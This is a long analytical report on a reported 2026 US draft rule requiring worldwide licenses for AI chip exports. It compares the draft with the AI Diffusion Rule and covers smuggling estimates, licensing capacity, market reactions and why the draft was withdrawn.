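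The more important objection was that the rule would help foreign competitors. Nvidia called it "unprecedented and misguided" and said it threatened economic growth worldwide. The Computer & Communications Industry Association warned that the rule could benefit the rivals it was meant to constrain. These critics spoke for companies that stood to lose sales, but their argument deserves attention, because a government that can't get enough American chips has a reason to look for other suppliers.

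In 2025 there were few alternatives to US chips. IFP estimated that China's output of AI chips would reach only 1 to 4 percent of US production that year, and Chinese companies needed those chips at home. The caps were therefore unlikely to shift much of the market to China immediately. The risk was greater for later years, because a country planning a national data center might have started designing it around Chinese chips well before China could supply them in quantity.

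The Trump administration also cited the burden on American companies when it stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025. Lobbying by those companies probably contributed to the decision, though Trump's officials may have wanted to drop a Biden-era rule anyway.

### The two rules compared

| Question | AI Diffusion Rule | The draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a license? | Everyone on paper, but with exemptions for most buyers in allied countries and small buyers in most others | Virtually every buyer, with a conditional exemption below 1,000 chips |
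| What mainly decides the treatment? | The country of the data center and of its parent company | The number of chips |
| Are there caps? | Yes, outside the 18 allies | None reported |
| What do government assurances do? | Double a country's cap | Allow orders of up to 100,000 chips, according to Reuters; only needed above 200,000, according to Bloomberg |
| Must the buyer invest in the United States? | No, but universal operators must keep most of their computing power there or in allied countries | Possibly, above 200,000 chips |
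| Who monitors the chips? | Buyers sign certifications; approved operators report to BIS, which may audit them | Exporters monitor exempt buyers; US officials may visit larger sites |
| Are model weights covered? | Yes, for the most advanced closed models | Not mentioned, according to Reuters; left to individual licenses, according to Bloomberg |
| What happens to sales to China? | Presumption of denial continues | Existing controls continue |

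The last row doesn't show that, by the time Commerce circulated the draft, the separate January 2026 rule had moved some chip sales to China to case-by-case review. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, BIS confirmed in May 2026 guidance that the 2023 license requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad had stayed in force throughout.

### Three buyers under both rules

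To see the difference, suppose that three buyers place orders in March 2026 and that BIS is fully enforcing one rule or the other. Each buyer will own the chips it orders, has no other chips and has no Chinese parent company. Unless stated otherwise, its headquarters is in the country where it will use the chips.

**A Dutch university wants 800 GB300s.** The Netherlands is one of the 18 allies, so under the AI Diffusion Rule the university signs a certification and needs no license. The order totals 48 million TPP, which is small enough that the exporter doesn't have to send the certification to BIS.

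Under the draft, the Dutch university would need a license for its chips unless it accepted the monitoring and anti-clustering software that the exemption required. If it connected the chips to a partner's supercomputer, it would probably have to apply for a license. The review would be fairly simple, but the university would still be worse off than under the Biden rule.

A Polish university that wanted 800 GB300s might not be worse off under the draft. The Diffusion Rule put Poland in the middle group of countries, where the exception for small orders covered only 448 GB300s a year. The university could have bought 448 in December and the other 352 in January, or applied for a license and used 6 percent of Poland's cap. The draft's exemption would have let it buy all 800 at once if it accepted the monitoring.

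**An Indian cloud company wants 50,000 GB300s.** The order comes to 3 billion TPP, almost four times India's cap under the AI Diffusion Rule and nearly twice what the cap would have been if India had given assurances to double it. The company therefore has to become an approved national operator. That status allows it 31,650 chips in March 2026, about 44,800 in April and 58,000 in July, so it can get all 50,000 that summer if it passes the security review.

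Under the draft, the company would have needed preclearance and a license. According to Reuters, the Indian government would also have had to give assurances to Washington, and the company might have had to allow visits by US officials. No reported limit would have stopped it from getting all 50,000 chips immediately, but officials could have refused the whole order. The company could have planned around the Biden rule's published quarterly limits, whereas its schedule under the draft would have depended on the US and Indian governments reaching an agreement.

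**A French company wants 250,000 GB300s for one project.** France was among the 18 allies, so the AI Diffusion Rule set no limit on the order. The company signs the same certification as the Dutch university, but this time the exporter sends it to BIS. The order doesn't need a license, even though its 15 billion TPP is about 19 times the entire cap for India.

Under the draft, the same project falls in the top level. The French government has to join talks with Washington, and it or the company may have to invest in American data centers. At the earlier estimate of $28,600 per chip, matching the cost of the chips one for one means investing about $7 billion. Two unrelated French companies that each owned 125,000 of the chips might avoid this condition, but they could still expect visits from US officials.

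Ownership mattered under the Biden rule too. If the French company's ultimate parent had been in the Emirates, the company could not have used the exemption for allies. As an approved national operator, it could have had at most 31,650 GB300s in France in March 2026.

### Was the draft "diffusion 2.0"?

An industry source told Axios the draft was "diffusion 2.0." The label fits the draft's reach, since both rules required licenses worldwide, separated routine sales from sensitive ones by the number of chips, and called for security commitments from foreign governments. BIS had estimated that the AI Diffusion Rule would add about 800 submissions. The draft lacked that rule's exemption for allies, so it would probably have added more, unless most small buyers had qualified for the draft's own exemption.

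Commerce's denial is more convincing about how the rules worked. The draft reportedly dropped the three groups of countries and the fixed national caps, and added investment as a condition. Alper and Nellis wrote that it departed "markedly" from Biden's approach, which was based on exempting close allies from most restrictions. But this change made the draft more burdensome for those allies, and Commerce had condemned the Biden rule as "burdensome," among other things.

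Tom's Hardware's *US gov't preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware* called the draft "considerably stricter" than the AI Diffusion Rule. That is right for the 18 allies, whose companies would have needed a license instead of a certification, but much less certain for the middle group. An Indian or Polish buyer could have obtained more chips under the draft than under the caps if officials had approved most applications, but could have been worse off if they had refused many or taken months to decide.

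The draft would also have given officials more room to bargain. Saif Khan, a former Biden national security official now at IFP, told Reuters that it could help prevent chips from being diverted to China and make the largest AI supercomputers more secure. But he called the license requirements "overly broad" and said their global reach raised concerns that the administration wanted leverage over allies rather than security. The Biden rule had also given Washington leverage, by letting it decide which countries to put on the favored list and which operators to approve. But France was already on that list, so a French buyer would have had nothing to negotiate under that rule.

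## Would worldwide licensing have kept AI chips from China?

The security argument for licensing every sale is that US officials could review orders before the chips ship. In the largest known smuggling schemes, a company in a third country orders AI chips, says they are for its own data center and sends them on to China. In early 2026 most buyers in Malaysia or Singapore needed no US license, so officials might not have looked at an order until the chips were gone.

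Under a worldwide licensing requirement, each buyer would have had to tell BIS who it was, where the chips would go and how many it wanted before any were shipped. BIS could then have compared this record with what inspectors found, and chips missing from the declared site would have suggested diversion. BIS can also attach conditions to a license, so it could have barred buyers from renting computing power to Chinese companies, as some licenses for the Emirates reportedly did.

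### How many chips do smugglers send to China?

The most detailed estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power. Epoch estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total AI computing power and equals roughly 260,000 GB300s at 8-bit precision, more than the draft rule's highest threshold.

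Epoch estimated this figure in two ways. It first looked at chips leaving the legal supply chain and collected 12 alleged cases, totaling about 282,000 H100 equivalents, from indictments and press investigations. It reduced that total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling.

The result depends heavily on the detection rate, which Epoch had to guess. Its range is 10 to 80 percent, with a middle value of 25 percent that was influenced by figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 150,000 H100 equivalents from the known cases had reached China, for example, the true total would be 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10 percent, 600,000 at 25 percent and under 190,000 at 80 percent.

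Epoch's other approach started from the Chinese market, where selling the chips is legal. Reporters had found dozens of dealers there. Epoch multiplied the likely number of dealers, 38 to 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, 204 to 12,000, and added an allowance for buyers that didn't use a dealer. The median estimate was 700,000 H100 equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the cases.

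Two earlier estimates were lower, but their ranges overlap with Epoch's. In 2025, CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated smuggling in 2024 by extrapolating from known cases. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended that work to 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 percent range, as given by Epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 chips |
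| Zakaria | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

The three estimates are only partly independent, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed much of its market model from CNAS. Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, but so could differences in how the two countries record goods that pass through a third port.

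Smuggling also continued after the period that most known cases cover. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, examined Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. It concluded that China was still obtaining restricted chips, partly through resale by non-Chinese companies.

### What a license might have changed in the known cases

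In March 2026, six days after Commerce withdrew the draft, US authorities arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors accuse him and two others of conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* calls this the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. The charges are unproven, and Epoch notes that the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China.

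The case supports the argument for licensing in one important way. According to the indictment, the company that ordered the servers could not have stored or used so many. An official reviewing a license application could have asked where the buyer's data center was and how much power it had, and might have stopped the first big order. BIS put a hold on shipments to the company only after the scheme was under way.

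The defendants also allegedly forged documents and used dummy equipment to pass audits, according to *AI Chip Smuggling* by BISI, a London research institute. In another case that month, authorities arrested three people who had allegedly signed false statements that an order of 750 servers, worth about $170 million, was not going to China. People willing to do this would probably lie on a license application too. A record of declared destinations would help catch them only if someone visited the site and could tell a working server from a dummy.

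The draft's size levels would have focused scrutiny roughly where it was most needed. The two largest cases on Epoch's list, Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged total. Seven of the other ten cases involved less computing power than 1,000 GB300s and might have qualified for the exemption, but together they make up under 3 percent of the total. Their true share is probably larger, since small schemes may be harder to detect. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. For orders that small, the draft would have relied mainly on the exporter to monitor them.

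Better records might also have strengthened deterrence. On February 24, two days before Commerce sent out the draft, BIS enforcement head David Peters told Congress that the maximum fine for a violation was usually twice the value of the transaction (Peters 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). He considered this too low. Epoch found that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, a markup of 50 to 100 percent. If the government caught one transaction in four and always imposed the maximum fine, the average fine across all transactions would be half the value of the goods, equal to the smallest markup. If licensing doubled the odds of getting caught, the average fine would equal the largest markup. Prison sentences and seized goods add to the deterrent in both cases.

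A license requirement can fail even without forgery. According to Quartz (2026), the issue behind BIS's May 2026 guidance on Chinese-owned companies abroad was whether those with operations in places such as Malaysia had been able to acquire advanced chips despite the 2023 requirement. A worldwide requirement would have helped by simplifying the rule, because exporters would not have had to work out who owned a buyer before deciding whether to apply for a license.

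### Chinese companies that rent chips abroad

A Chinese company can avoid smuggling by renting chips in another country's data center. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, describes remote access as "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the hardware. When Epoch published its estimate in April 2026, US rules generally permitted such rentals, with limits on certain users and uses. Epoch therefore left rentals out of its estimate, which understates how much American computing power Chinese companies could use. It is much less clear how much they rent in Southeast Asia, because a rental leaves no customs record and data centers rarely publish their customers' names.

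License terms would have been most useful for limiting chip rentals, which were legal, because BIS would not have had to prove that anyone had smuggled anything. But the terms would have applied only to newly licensed chips. Data centers could have kept renting out chips they had imported earlier, unless BIS wrote a separate rule on remote access, as it did that November.

A ban on Chinese customers also works only if the data center knows who its customers are, and a Chinese developer could rent through a shell company. To enforce it, BIS would have needed customer records and people to check them.

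The Departments of Defense, Energy and State also review license applications, but BIS has sometimes removed conditions after the departments had agreed on them. Defense officials identified seven such licenses, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five of them and replied that the conditions repeated existing promises or did not apply to the sale. GAO also found that the reviewing departments lacked easy access to BIS's background reports on foreign buyers. Some officials had recommended denying an application just to start a dispute procedure in which they would see the whole file. A worldwide record of chip sales would be less useful if reviewers could not readily consult it.

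### Could BIS have run the system?

BIS had 585 funded positions in fiscal year 2024, about 9 percent of them vacant, according to GAO. Only 218, one more than in 2013, were in Export Administration, which handles licenses. The number of applications it processed rose by 53 percent between 2013 and 2023, to 37,943, or about 174 for each position. GAO found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many people it needed. Several longtime officials had left by January 2026, when *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) described BIS as a 500-person agency.

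BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, a fifth fewer than in 2023, and took longer over them. Companies report waits much longer than the official averages.

| Applications | Source | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All, 2023 | BIS | 38 days on average |
| All, 2024 | BIS | 60 days on average |
| All, 2025 | BIS | 62 days on average |
| Chips for allies such as Canada, Japan and the UK, first half of 2025 | Semiconductor Industry Association | 76 days on average |
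| Technology exporters' applications, 2026 survey | CSIS | Over 180 days on average, according to more than half of respondents |

The figure for allies comes from Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a reprinted Bloomberg story. It is the most relevant figure because it covers the kind of sale that the draft would have added to the licensing system. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* also found that nearly a third of respondents reported reviews of more than 300 days.

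Both the official average and the survey results could be accurate. BIS's average covers only applications it has processed, so an application still pending after a year does not raise it. Some companies had applications pending for one to two years, according to the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026). The survey may overstate typical delays, however, because companies with long delays have more reason to answer a survey about them, and technology exporters tend to submit difficult cases.

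Commerce published no estimate of how many applications the draft would have added, but a rough calculation is possible. Epoch put the smuggled total at about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, which implies a world stock of about 22 million H100 equivalents. If buyers outside the United States and China purchased a tenth of that amount in a year, their purchases would equal about 870,000 GB300s.

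| Average application | Extra applications a year | Increase over 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB300s | 870 | 3% |
| 300 GB300s | 2,900 | 10% |
| 100 GB300s | 8,700 | 29% |

The lowest figure is close to the 800 submissions that BIS expected from the AI Diffusion Rule. The highest would have brought the total to about 39,200, slightly more than BIS processed in 2023. Purchases could easily be twice as large as assumed here, but the draft would have exempted some of the smallest orders. BIS could therefore probably have handled the applications at its 2023 pace.

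The difficulty of each application would have been a bigger problem. A large cluster might have needed preclearance, assurances from a foreign government and a site visit. In fiscal year 2025, BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries for all controlled products, but only 54 were pre-license checks, made before the goods shipped. If the 870,000 chips had gone into clusters of 10,000, they would have filled 87 sites a year. Checking each site in advance would have more than doubled the number of pre-license checks.

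Few officials were available to make these visits. In June 2025 BIS had 12 export control officers abroad and wanted 30 (Axios, *BIS head defends budget hike request*, 2025). A year later, Kessler counted 25 enforcement officials overseas and asked Congress for 65 (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). He also wanted to expand the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669, because its resources were "spread too thin". The same budget sought only 38 more positions for Export Administration, for technical experts who would support enforcement. If 38 people processed ordinary applications instead, they could handle about 6,600 a year at the 2023 workload.

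More staff might not have fixed the delays, because some seem to come from policy. BIS says it has ended the Biden administration's "rubber-stamping" of applications. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, cited reports that Kessler himself was holding up applications so that he could review large numbers of documents. If that is right, a worldwide requirement would have put routine sales to Norway and Japan in the same queue.

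### Allies, Huawei and leverage

The most practical objection is that licensing exports to trusted allies would have taken up officials' limited time with low-risk applications. An official who spends a day on a Dutch university's application cannot spend it on one from a new company in Malaysia with no known data center. A presumption of approval for allies would have reduced this work, but officials would still have had to read each application.

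Critics also worry that delays would push buyers to Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips. Nvidia brings out a new generation about once a year, so a six-month wait is about half the time between generations. But Huawei has few chips to offer. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that Huawei's production would equal about 5 percent of Nvidia's in total computing power in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. These figures assume that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate.

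Most buyers facing a delay would therefore probably have waited or rented from an American cloud company. China could still have supplied a few politically important projects, and a government that had waited months for a US license might have been more willing to accept. That risk is a weak argument against requiring licenses, though it is a reason to decide applications quickly.

The concern about trade leverage is harder to answer, because a broad power to refuse chips can serve purposes other than security. Khan, the former Biden official, accepted that the draft could help against diversion but feared that its worldwide reach was meant for bargaining with allies. The investment condition supports his suspicion. BIS also reported that it had already worked with US trade negotiators to obtain promises on export controls in trade agreements with several countries. Those promises served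 a security purpose, but Washington could also delay chips to win a trade concession.

The reply to Khan is that smugglers choose their routes according to the rules. If BIS required licenses only for known transit countries, smugglers could open a front company in another country. The Super Micro servers allegedly traveled through Southeast Asia and Taiwan, which was one of the 18 allies that the AI Diffusion Rule had restricted least. The list of suspect countries has also grown. Commerce's unpublished plan of July 2025 covered Malaysia and Thailand. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule named both of those countries, as well as Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, because of diversion risks.

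This is a good argument for collecting information worldwide, but not for requiring prior approval of every sale. BIS could have required exporters to report each large sale to an ally, with the buyer, the site and the number of chips, and kept full license reviews for riskier buyers. It already had a model in Notified Advanced Computing, the license exception it created in 2023. Reports would have given inspectors much the same record to check and shown any sudden rise in orders from an unfamiliar country. BIS would have had less power to stop a suspicious sale in advance, but also fewer opportunities to delay sales to allies.

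## How did investors, companies and foreign governments react?

Bloomberg's report of March 5, 2026 briefly pushed down chip stocks. Nvidia fell by as much as 1.9 percent that day and AMD by 2.3 percent, according to *Washington* (2026), an article in the data center trade publication Capacity. Nvidia recovered to close up 0.2 percent, while AMD closed down 1.3 percent, Axios (2026) reported. Analysts at Fudan University wrote that the news "sent shock waves through Wall Street", which seems exaggerated given that Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, ended the day higher.

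Nvidia rose while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.6 percent. Schwab Network (2026), a financial news channel, listed information technology as one of the day's two best-performing sectors. AMD fell, trailing the S&P 500 by 0.7 percentage points. But the draft would have restricted both companies' foreign sales in much the same way, so it does not explain why their stocks moved in opposite directions.

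### How much of the movement came from the draft?

Nvidia fell another 3.01 percent the next day, Friday, March 6. International Business Times Australia (2026) blamed both the export reports and rising tension in the Middle East. The United States and Israel were fighting Iran, and drones had struck Amazon data centers. Early that afternoon, Lahiri (2026) reported in *Tech Sell-Off Intensifies* that the PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, was down more than 2 percent. The Nasdaq Composite, a broader index with many technology companies, was down almost as much, so news about chip exports probably explains only a small part of the fall.

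By Monday evening Nvidia's shares had regained most of Friday's loss and stood at $182.65. AllMind's *Stock Market Today, March 9* (2026) linked the rise to products investors expected Nvidia to announce at its annual conference.

Commerce withdrew the draft on Friday, March 13. On the next trading day Nvidia rose 1.63 percent, less than the chip index did. Briefing.com's *Stocks rebound on oil retreat ahead of FOMC decision* (2026) credited the market's gains mainly to falling oil prices. It also reported that Huang had raised his forecast of orders for Nvidia's two latest chip generations in his conference speech, from $500 billion by 2026 to at least $1 trillion by 2027. The article did not mention the export rule. For comparison, the table includes Nvidia's fall after its February earnings, reported in Briefing.com's *NVIDIA pullback weighs on market* (2026).

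| Date | Event | Nvidia's close | Change | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 26 | First trading day after Nvidia's earnings report | $184.89 | −5.49% | S&P 500 −0.5% |
| March 5 | Press reports the draft | $183.34 | +0.2% | S&P 500 −0.6% |
| March 6 | Fighting in the Middle East, more export news | $177.82 | −3.01% | Chip index down over 2% during the day |
| March 16 | First trading day after the withdrawal | $183.19 | +1.63% | Chip index +2.0% |

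Nvidia's shares thus cost 15 cents less after the withdrawal than on the evening of the first reports. That does not prove that investors thought the rule harmless. In principle, news of a possible rule should lower a company's share price by roughly

probability that the rule takes effect × share of the company's value it would destroy.

A fall of 1.9 percent could mean that investors saw a one-in-ten chance of a rule that would cost Nvidia 19 percent of its value, or an even chance of a 3.8 percent loss. Investors had reason to think the rule unlikely, since Bloomberg had warned that Commerce might rewrite or drop the draft. If they had still been worried on March 13, the withdrawal should have lifted Nvidia more than the average chip company, but it did not. The draft therefore probably explains the dip on March 5 and perhaps a little of the fall on March 6, but it had no visible effect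 after that.

Phillips (2026), in *Analyst*, an opinion piece on an investment site, argued that uncertainty over exports was already hurting chip stocks, because Nvidia had lost about 1.7 percent since the start of the year and Qualcomm nearly 19.4 percent. But most of that period came before anyone had reported the draft, and Qualcomm earns most of its money from phone chips. Nvidia had also lost three times that 1.7 percent in a single day in February.

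### What analysts expected

Stacy Rasgon, who covers chip companies for the research firm Bernstein, thought the rules would let Washington "gate-keep AI exports", according to Yahoo Finance's *Proposed U.S. AI chip export licensing could slow global adoption, Bernstein says*. He did not think they were meant as an export ban, and he suggested that the direct commercial impact on Nvidia might be limited.

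The shortage of AI chips makes that plausible. While a Norwegian buyer waited for a license, Nvidia could probably have sold the same chips to an American company. Licensing would then have affected who got chips first more than how many Nvidia sold. Once supply caught up with demand, however, Nvidia would have lost a sale whenever a foreign buyer was refused a license.

Phillips was more pessimistic and pointed to the cost of earlier controls. Nvidia had left Chinese data center sales out of its forecast of about $78 billion in revenue for the quarter. AMD had recorded about $440 million in inventory and related charges in its 2025 financial year because of restrictions on its MI308 chip, and it expected its quarterly sales in China to fall from about $390 million to $100 million. But these losses all came from controls on China, where the United States had set out to block sales. The draft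 mainly concerned buyers to whom Washington was willing to allow sales on conditions, so it was more likely to delay sales than to block them.

Phillips also argued that every week a buyer spent waiting for approval would help Huawei expand abroad, though Huawei had too few chips to replace Nvidia quickly. After the withdrawal, Yahoo Finance's *Government Drops Sweeping AI Chip Export Rules* said the decision removed a near-term constraint on Nvidia's growth abroad, but that the restrictions on China remained.

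### Why were the chipmakers so quiet?

Nvidia and AMD did not immediately respond to requests for comment from Reuters and Axios on March 5. The best-known industry criticism came from an unnamed source who, speaking to Axios, called the draft rule "diffusion 2.0". In January 2025, by contrast, Nvidia had criticized the AI Diffusion Rule under its own name.

In 2025 Nvidia attacked a published rule from an administration with a week left in office. In March 2026 it had no official text to criticize, and a White House official was already telling reporters that the draft did not reflect the president's policy. Nvidia also needed Commerce's permission to sell H200s to China, so a public quarrel with the department could have cost it sales. The company may have preferred to make its case privately, though there is no direct evidence of its motives.

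Phillips expected American technology companies to fight the rule hard, because each restriction reduces the number of customers they can reach. They had little time to fight it publicly, since Commerce withdrew the draft eight days after the first reports. Chipmakers also had a reason to want some kind of rule, because they had been waiting since May 2025 to learn how the administration would treat their exports.

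### Cloud companies and data center operators

Capacity pointed out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google would have needed the same licenses as foreign operators for their data centers abroad. That would have been less favorable to them than the AI Diffusion Rule, under which they could have sought universal operator status.

In other ways the draft would have favored the American cloud companies. Their data centers in the United States would have needed no export license, and foreign customers could have rented computing power there over the internet instead of waiting for chips. The largest American companies were also investing heavily at home already, which might have helped them meet a demand for matching investment.

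For operators abroad, Capacity expected licensing to make planning harder. Buyers already waited months for the best AI chips, and a government review could have added to the wait. The cost of a delay depends on whether the building is ready. Take a site for 50,000 GB300s, which would need about 112 megawatts. At the earlier assumption of $15 million per megawatt, everything except the chips costs $1.7 billion. If the operator pays 10 percent a year for its capital, an empty building costs it

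$1.7 billion × 10% × days of delay ÷ 365.

The Semiconductor Industry Association reported an average delay of 76 days for chip licenses to allies in early 2025. A delay that long would cost about $35 million, or 2.5 percent of the price of the chips, and a 180-day delay would cost about $84 million, or 6 percent. An operator that applied early enough during construction might lose nothing. Uncertainty would have been the harder problem, because a bank might not lend $1.7 billion for a building if the US government could still refuse to license the chips for it.

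### Did any foreign government respond?

No government or data center operator in Europe, India, Japan, South Korea, Southeast Asia, the Gulf or Australia is known to have responded to the draft on the record.

Foreign governments may have been worried about the draft despite their public silence. Two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, had publicly objected to the earlier AI Diffusion Rule on the day it was announced in January 2025, because it restricted sales to some EU countries. The March draft would have restricted sales to all of them. But governments had only press reports to go on, and Commerce had described the matter as an internal discussion. A worried government could have asked Washington privately what was planned, and had no reason to pursue the matter after the draft was withdrawn eight days later.

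The Australian companies that saw an opportunity in US chip rules were discussing the AI Diffusion Rule, not the March 2026 draft. In Capital Brief's *Australia risks wasting AI opportunity under new US chip rules*, Dragan Dimitrovici, founder of the Melbourne-based Nvidia reseller Xenon Systems, said that Australia could become the AI computing center of Southeast Asia. He said the country could have billions of dollars' worth of AI systems within two to three years, and criticized his government for being slow to act. The data center operator NEXTDC made a similar case to its customers in *How US Trade Tariffs, the AI Diffusion Framework and Currency Tailwinds*, calling Australia's place among the 18 exempt allies a serious supply chain advantage.

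That advantage depended on other countries facing limits that Australia did not. Since the draft reportedly had no exemption for allies, Australia could have kept an advantage only if US officials had approved its applications faster or more often than those of other countries.

### The debate about dependence on American chips

Under the draft, several sovereign computing programs that governments were funding to reduce their dependence on foreign technology would have needed American approval to start. Capacity wrote that governments in Europe, the Gulf and Southeast Asia had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to national AI strategies, and that much of this spending assumed access to Nvidia's chips.

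Capacity exaggerated when it called Nvidia's chips irreplaceable and named Google DeepMind among the developers that depend on them. Google trains its main models on chips it designs itself. But a government that wants to avoid US controls would gain little by switching from Nvidia to Google or AMD, because they are American companies too and their chips would be subject to the same export rules.

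Analysts at Fudan University called the Biden framework largely defensive and Trump's approach "more aggressive and transactional". In their view, a country might have needed White House approval to build critical digital infrastructure or train its own advanced models, and allies could have been forced to choose between digital sovereignty and advanced computing power. The draft would not have changed the controls on China, so this academic commentary deals mostly with other countries' interests. China stands to gain if those countries come to distrust American suppliers. No official reaction from Beijing has come to light.

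Allies already depended on the United States before the draft, because it could have required licenses for more countries at any time and they were relying on its choice not to. Under the draft, they would have had to ask permission for each large purchase, which would have given the United States regular opportunities to ask for something in return.

A refused license would have stopped an existing national data center from expanding or replacing its chips, which becomes a serious handicap within a few years. The center could still have used the chips it had, since ordinary chips keep working after delivery. But the draft's conditions could have extended American influence to those chips too, for instance if a buyer had to keep admitting inspectors to qualify for its next license.

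According to Axios, Trump regards chip exports as leverage in talks with other countries and would probably want some control over how much access each one gets. The British think tank Chatham House was skeptical of using export controls as leverage, though it was writing about China. Its *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), published six weeks after the withdrawal, argued that controls on chips and hardware alone would not stop China from developing advanced AI. US allies were less able to resist US demands than China, which was building its own chip industry. But each demand attached to a license would have given them another reason to pay for an alternative, even one slower and more expensive than Nvidia's chips.

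## Why did Commerce withdraw the draft?

Commerce gave no public reason for withdrawing the draft on March 13, 2026. The best-supported explanation is that people in the White House thought the draft would hinder the AI exports that President Trump wanted to promote. The direct evidence comes from two unnamed people, one of whom had already left government, and no known later testimony or reporting has settled the question.

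### Fifteen days under review

The draft had been with the White House budget office for a week when Bloomberg reported on it on March 5. The same day, a senior White House official told Axios that the draft "does not reflect what President Trump has said on export controls". The official also said it went against the administration's policy of encouraging exports of American AI. The budget office had until March 12 to send Commerce the results of the interagency review.

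On Friday, March 13, the budget office's website began to show that the review was over and that Commerce had withdrawn the draft. Freifeld reported for Reuters that the notice gave no reason and that Commerce did not immediately respond to a request for comment. A US official later said in a statement, "This supposed rule was always a draft and remains a draft." The official added that all the discussions reported in the press were "preliminary". Eastland (2026), in *US withdraws draft rule calling for global AI chip permits*, reported for Bloomberg that the comment came late that Friday.

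The statement that the rule was a draft was accurate, but it cannot explain why Commerce stopped a review it had started two weeks earlier, because every rule under interagency review is a draft.

Commerce withdrew the draft one day after the review results were due, so comments from other departments may have played a part, though none of those comments are public. Commerce still had time, because Executive Order 12866 normally allows 90 days for a review and permits extensions. Agencies also routinely revise drafts while the budget office is reviewing them. Commerce therefore probably withdrew the draft because it faced objections that quick edits could not resolve, or because someone wanted the draft off the public list of pending rules.

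Formally, Commerce made the decision itself. When the budget office returns a rule to the agency that wrote it, the executive order requires a written explanation, but an agency that withdraws its own rule does not have to give one. The White House can therefore press an agency to drop a rule without either of them having to put the reasons on record.

### A dispute over what the president wanted

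The White House official's objection is the strongest evidence of why Commerce withdrew the draft, because it came from inside the administration, eight days before the withdrawal. The White House was well placed to stop the draft, since the budget office is part of the president's executive office. But the objection was one unnamed person's account of the president's views, and Trump is not known to have commented on the draft himself.

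A former official told Freifeld on the day of the withdrawal that it likely reflected differing views within the administration on how to lead the world in AI while protecting national security. The former official may have spoken to people involved, but was probably making an informed guess, given the word "likely".

The disagreement was at least eight months old. In July 2025, two months after Commerce promised to replace the AI Diffusion Rule, Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* reported that the administration had not decided whether to replace it. The White House and Commerce were still debating the broader strategy. Some officials may therefore have opposed any worldwide rule in March 2026.

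Both supporters and opponents of the draft could cite the White House's AI Action Plan. The plan calls for exporting American AI, including chips, models and software, "to all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Requiring licenses for exports to Japan or Norway fits badly with that goal. But the technology news site BTW Media points out that the plan also calls for verifying where chips are, watching more closely for diversion and aligning export controls with those of allies. Commerce could have argued that the draft carried out this part of the plan.

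On March 16, three days after the withdrawal, another part of Commerce launched the American AI Exports Program. Commerce may have withdrawn the draft to avoid promoting chip exports while proposing to restrict them. No direct evidence supports this, and analysts at Fudan University treat the program and the draft as parallel initiatives rather than successive steps in one policy.

### Lutnick, Kessler and Sacks

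The draft could not have left Commerce without Lutnick's signature, so he had at least agreed to let other departments see it. He probably knew what he was signing. Bloomberg reported in an April 2026 investigation, reprinted by Transport Topics, that he often demanded the final word on matters ranging from chip licenses to staff travel. A person familiar with the bureau's operations told Bloomberg that this account was false.

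Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that Lutnick had once been said to be "on the outs" with the White House, partly because he went off message in television interviews. Axios did not connect his reported loss of favor with the draft. By June he had regained favor by imposing export controls on the AI developer Anthropic, which Axios described as effectively a licensing regime that could spread to other AI companies. So the White House does not seem to have opposed licensing on principle, though a control on one company's models is very different from a rule on chip sales to every country.

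Kessler headed BIS, which wrote the draft. Several people told Bloomberg that he insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license, though his predecessors had rarely weighed in on individual applications. A rule that sent almost every chip sale through his bureau would have suited this approach. Nazak Nikakhtar, who carried out the duties of Kessler's post during Trump's first term, praised him for replacing the Biden administration's country caps with confidential conditions on individual licenses, as in the Gulf deals.

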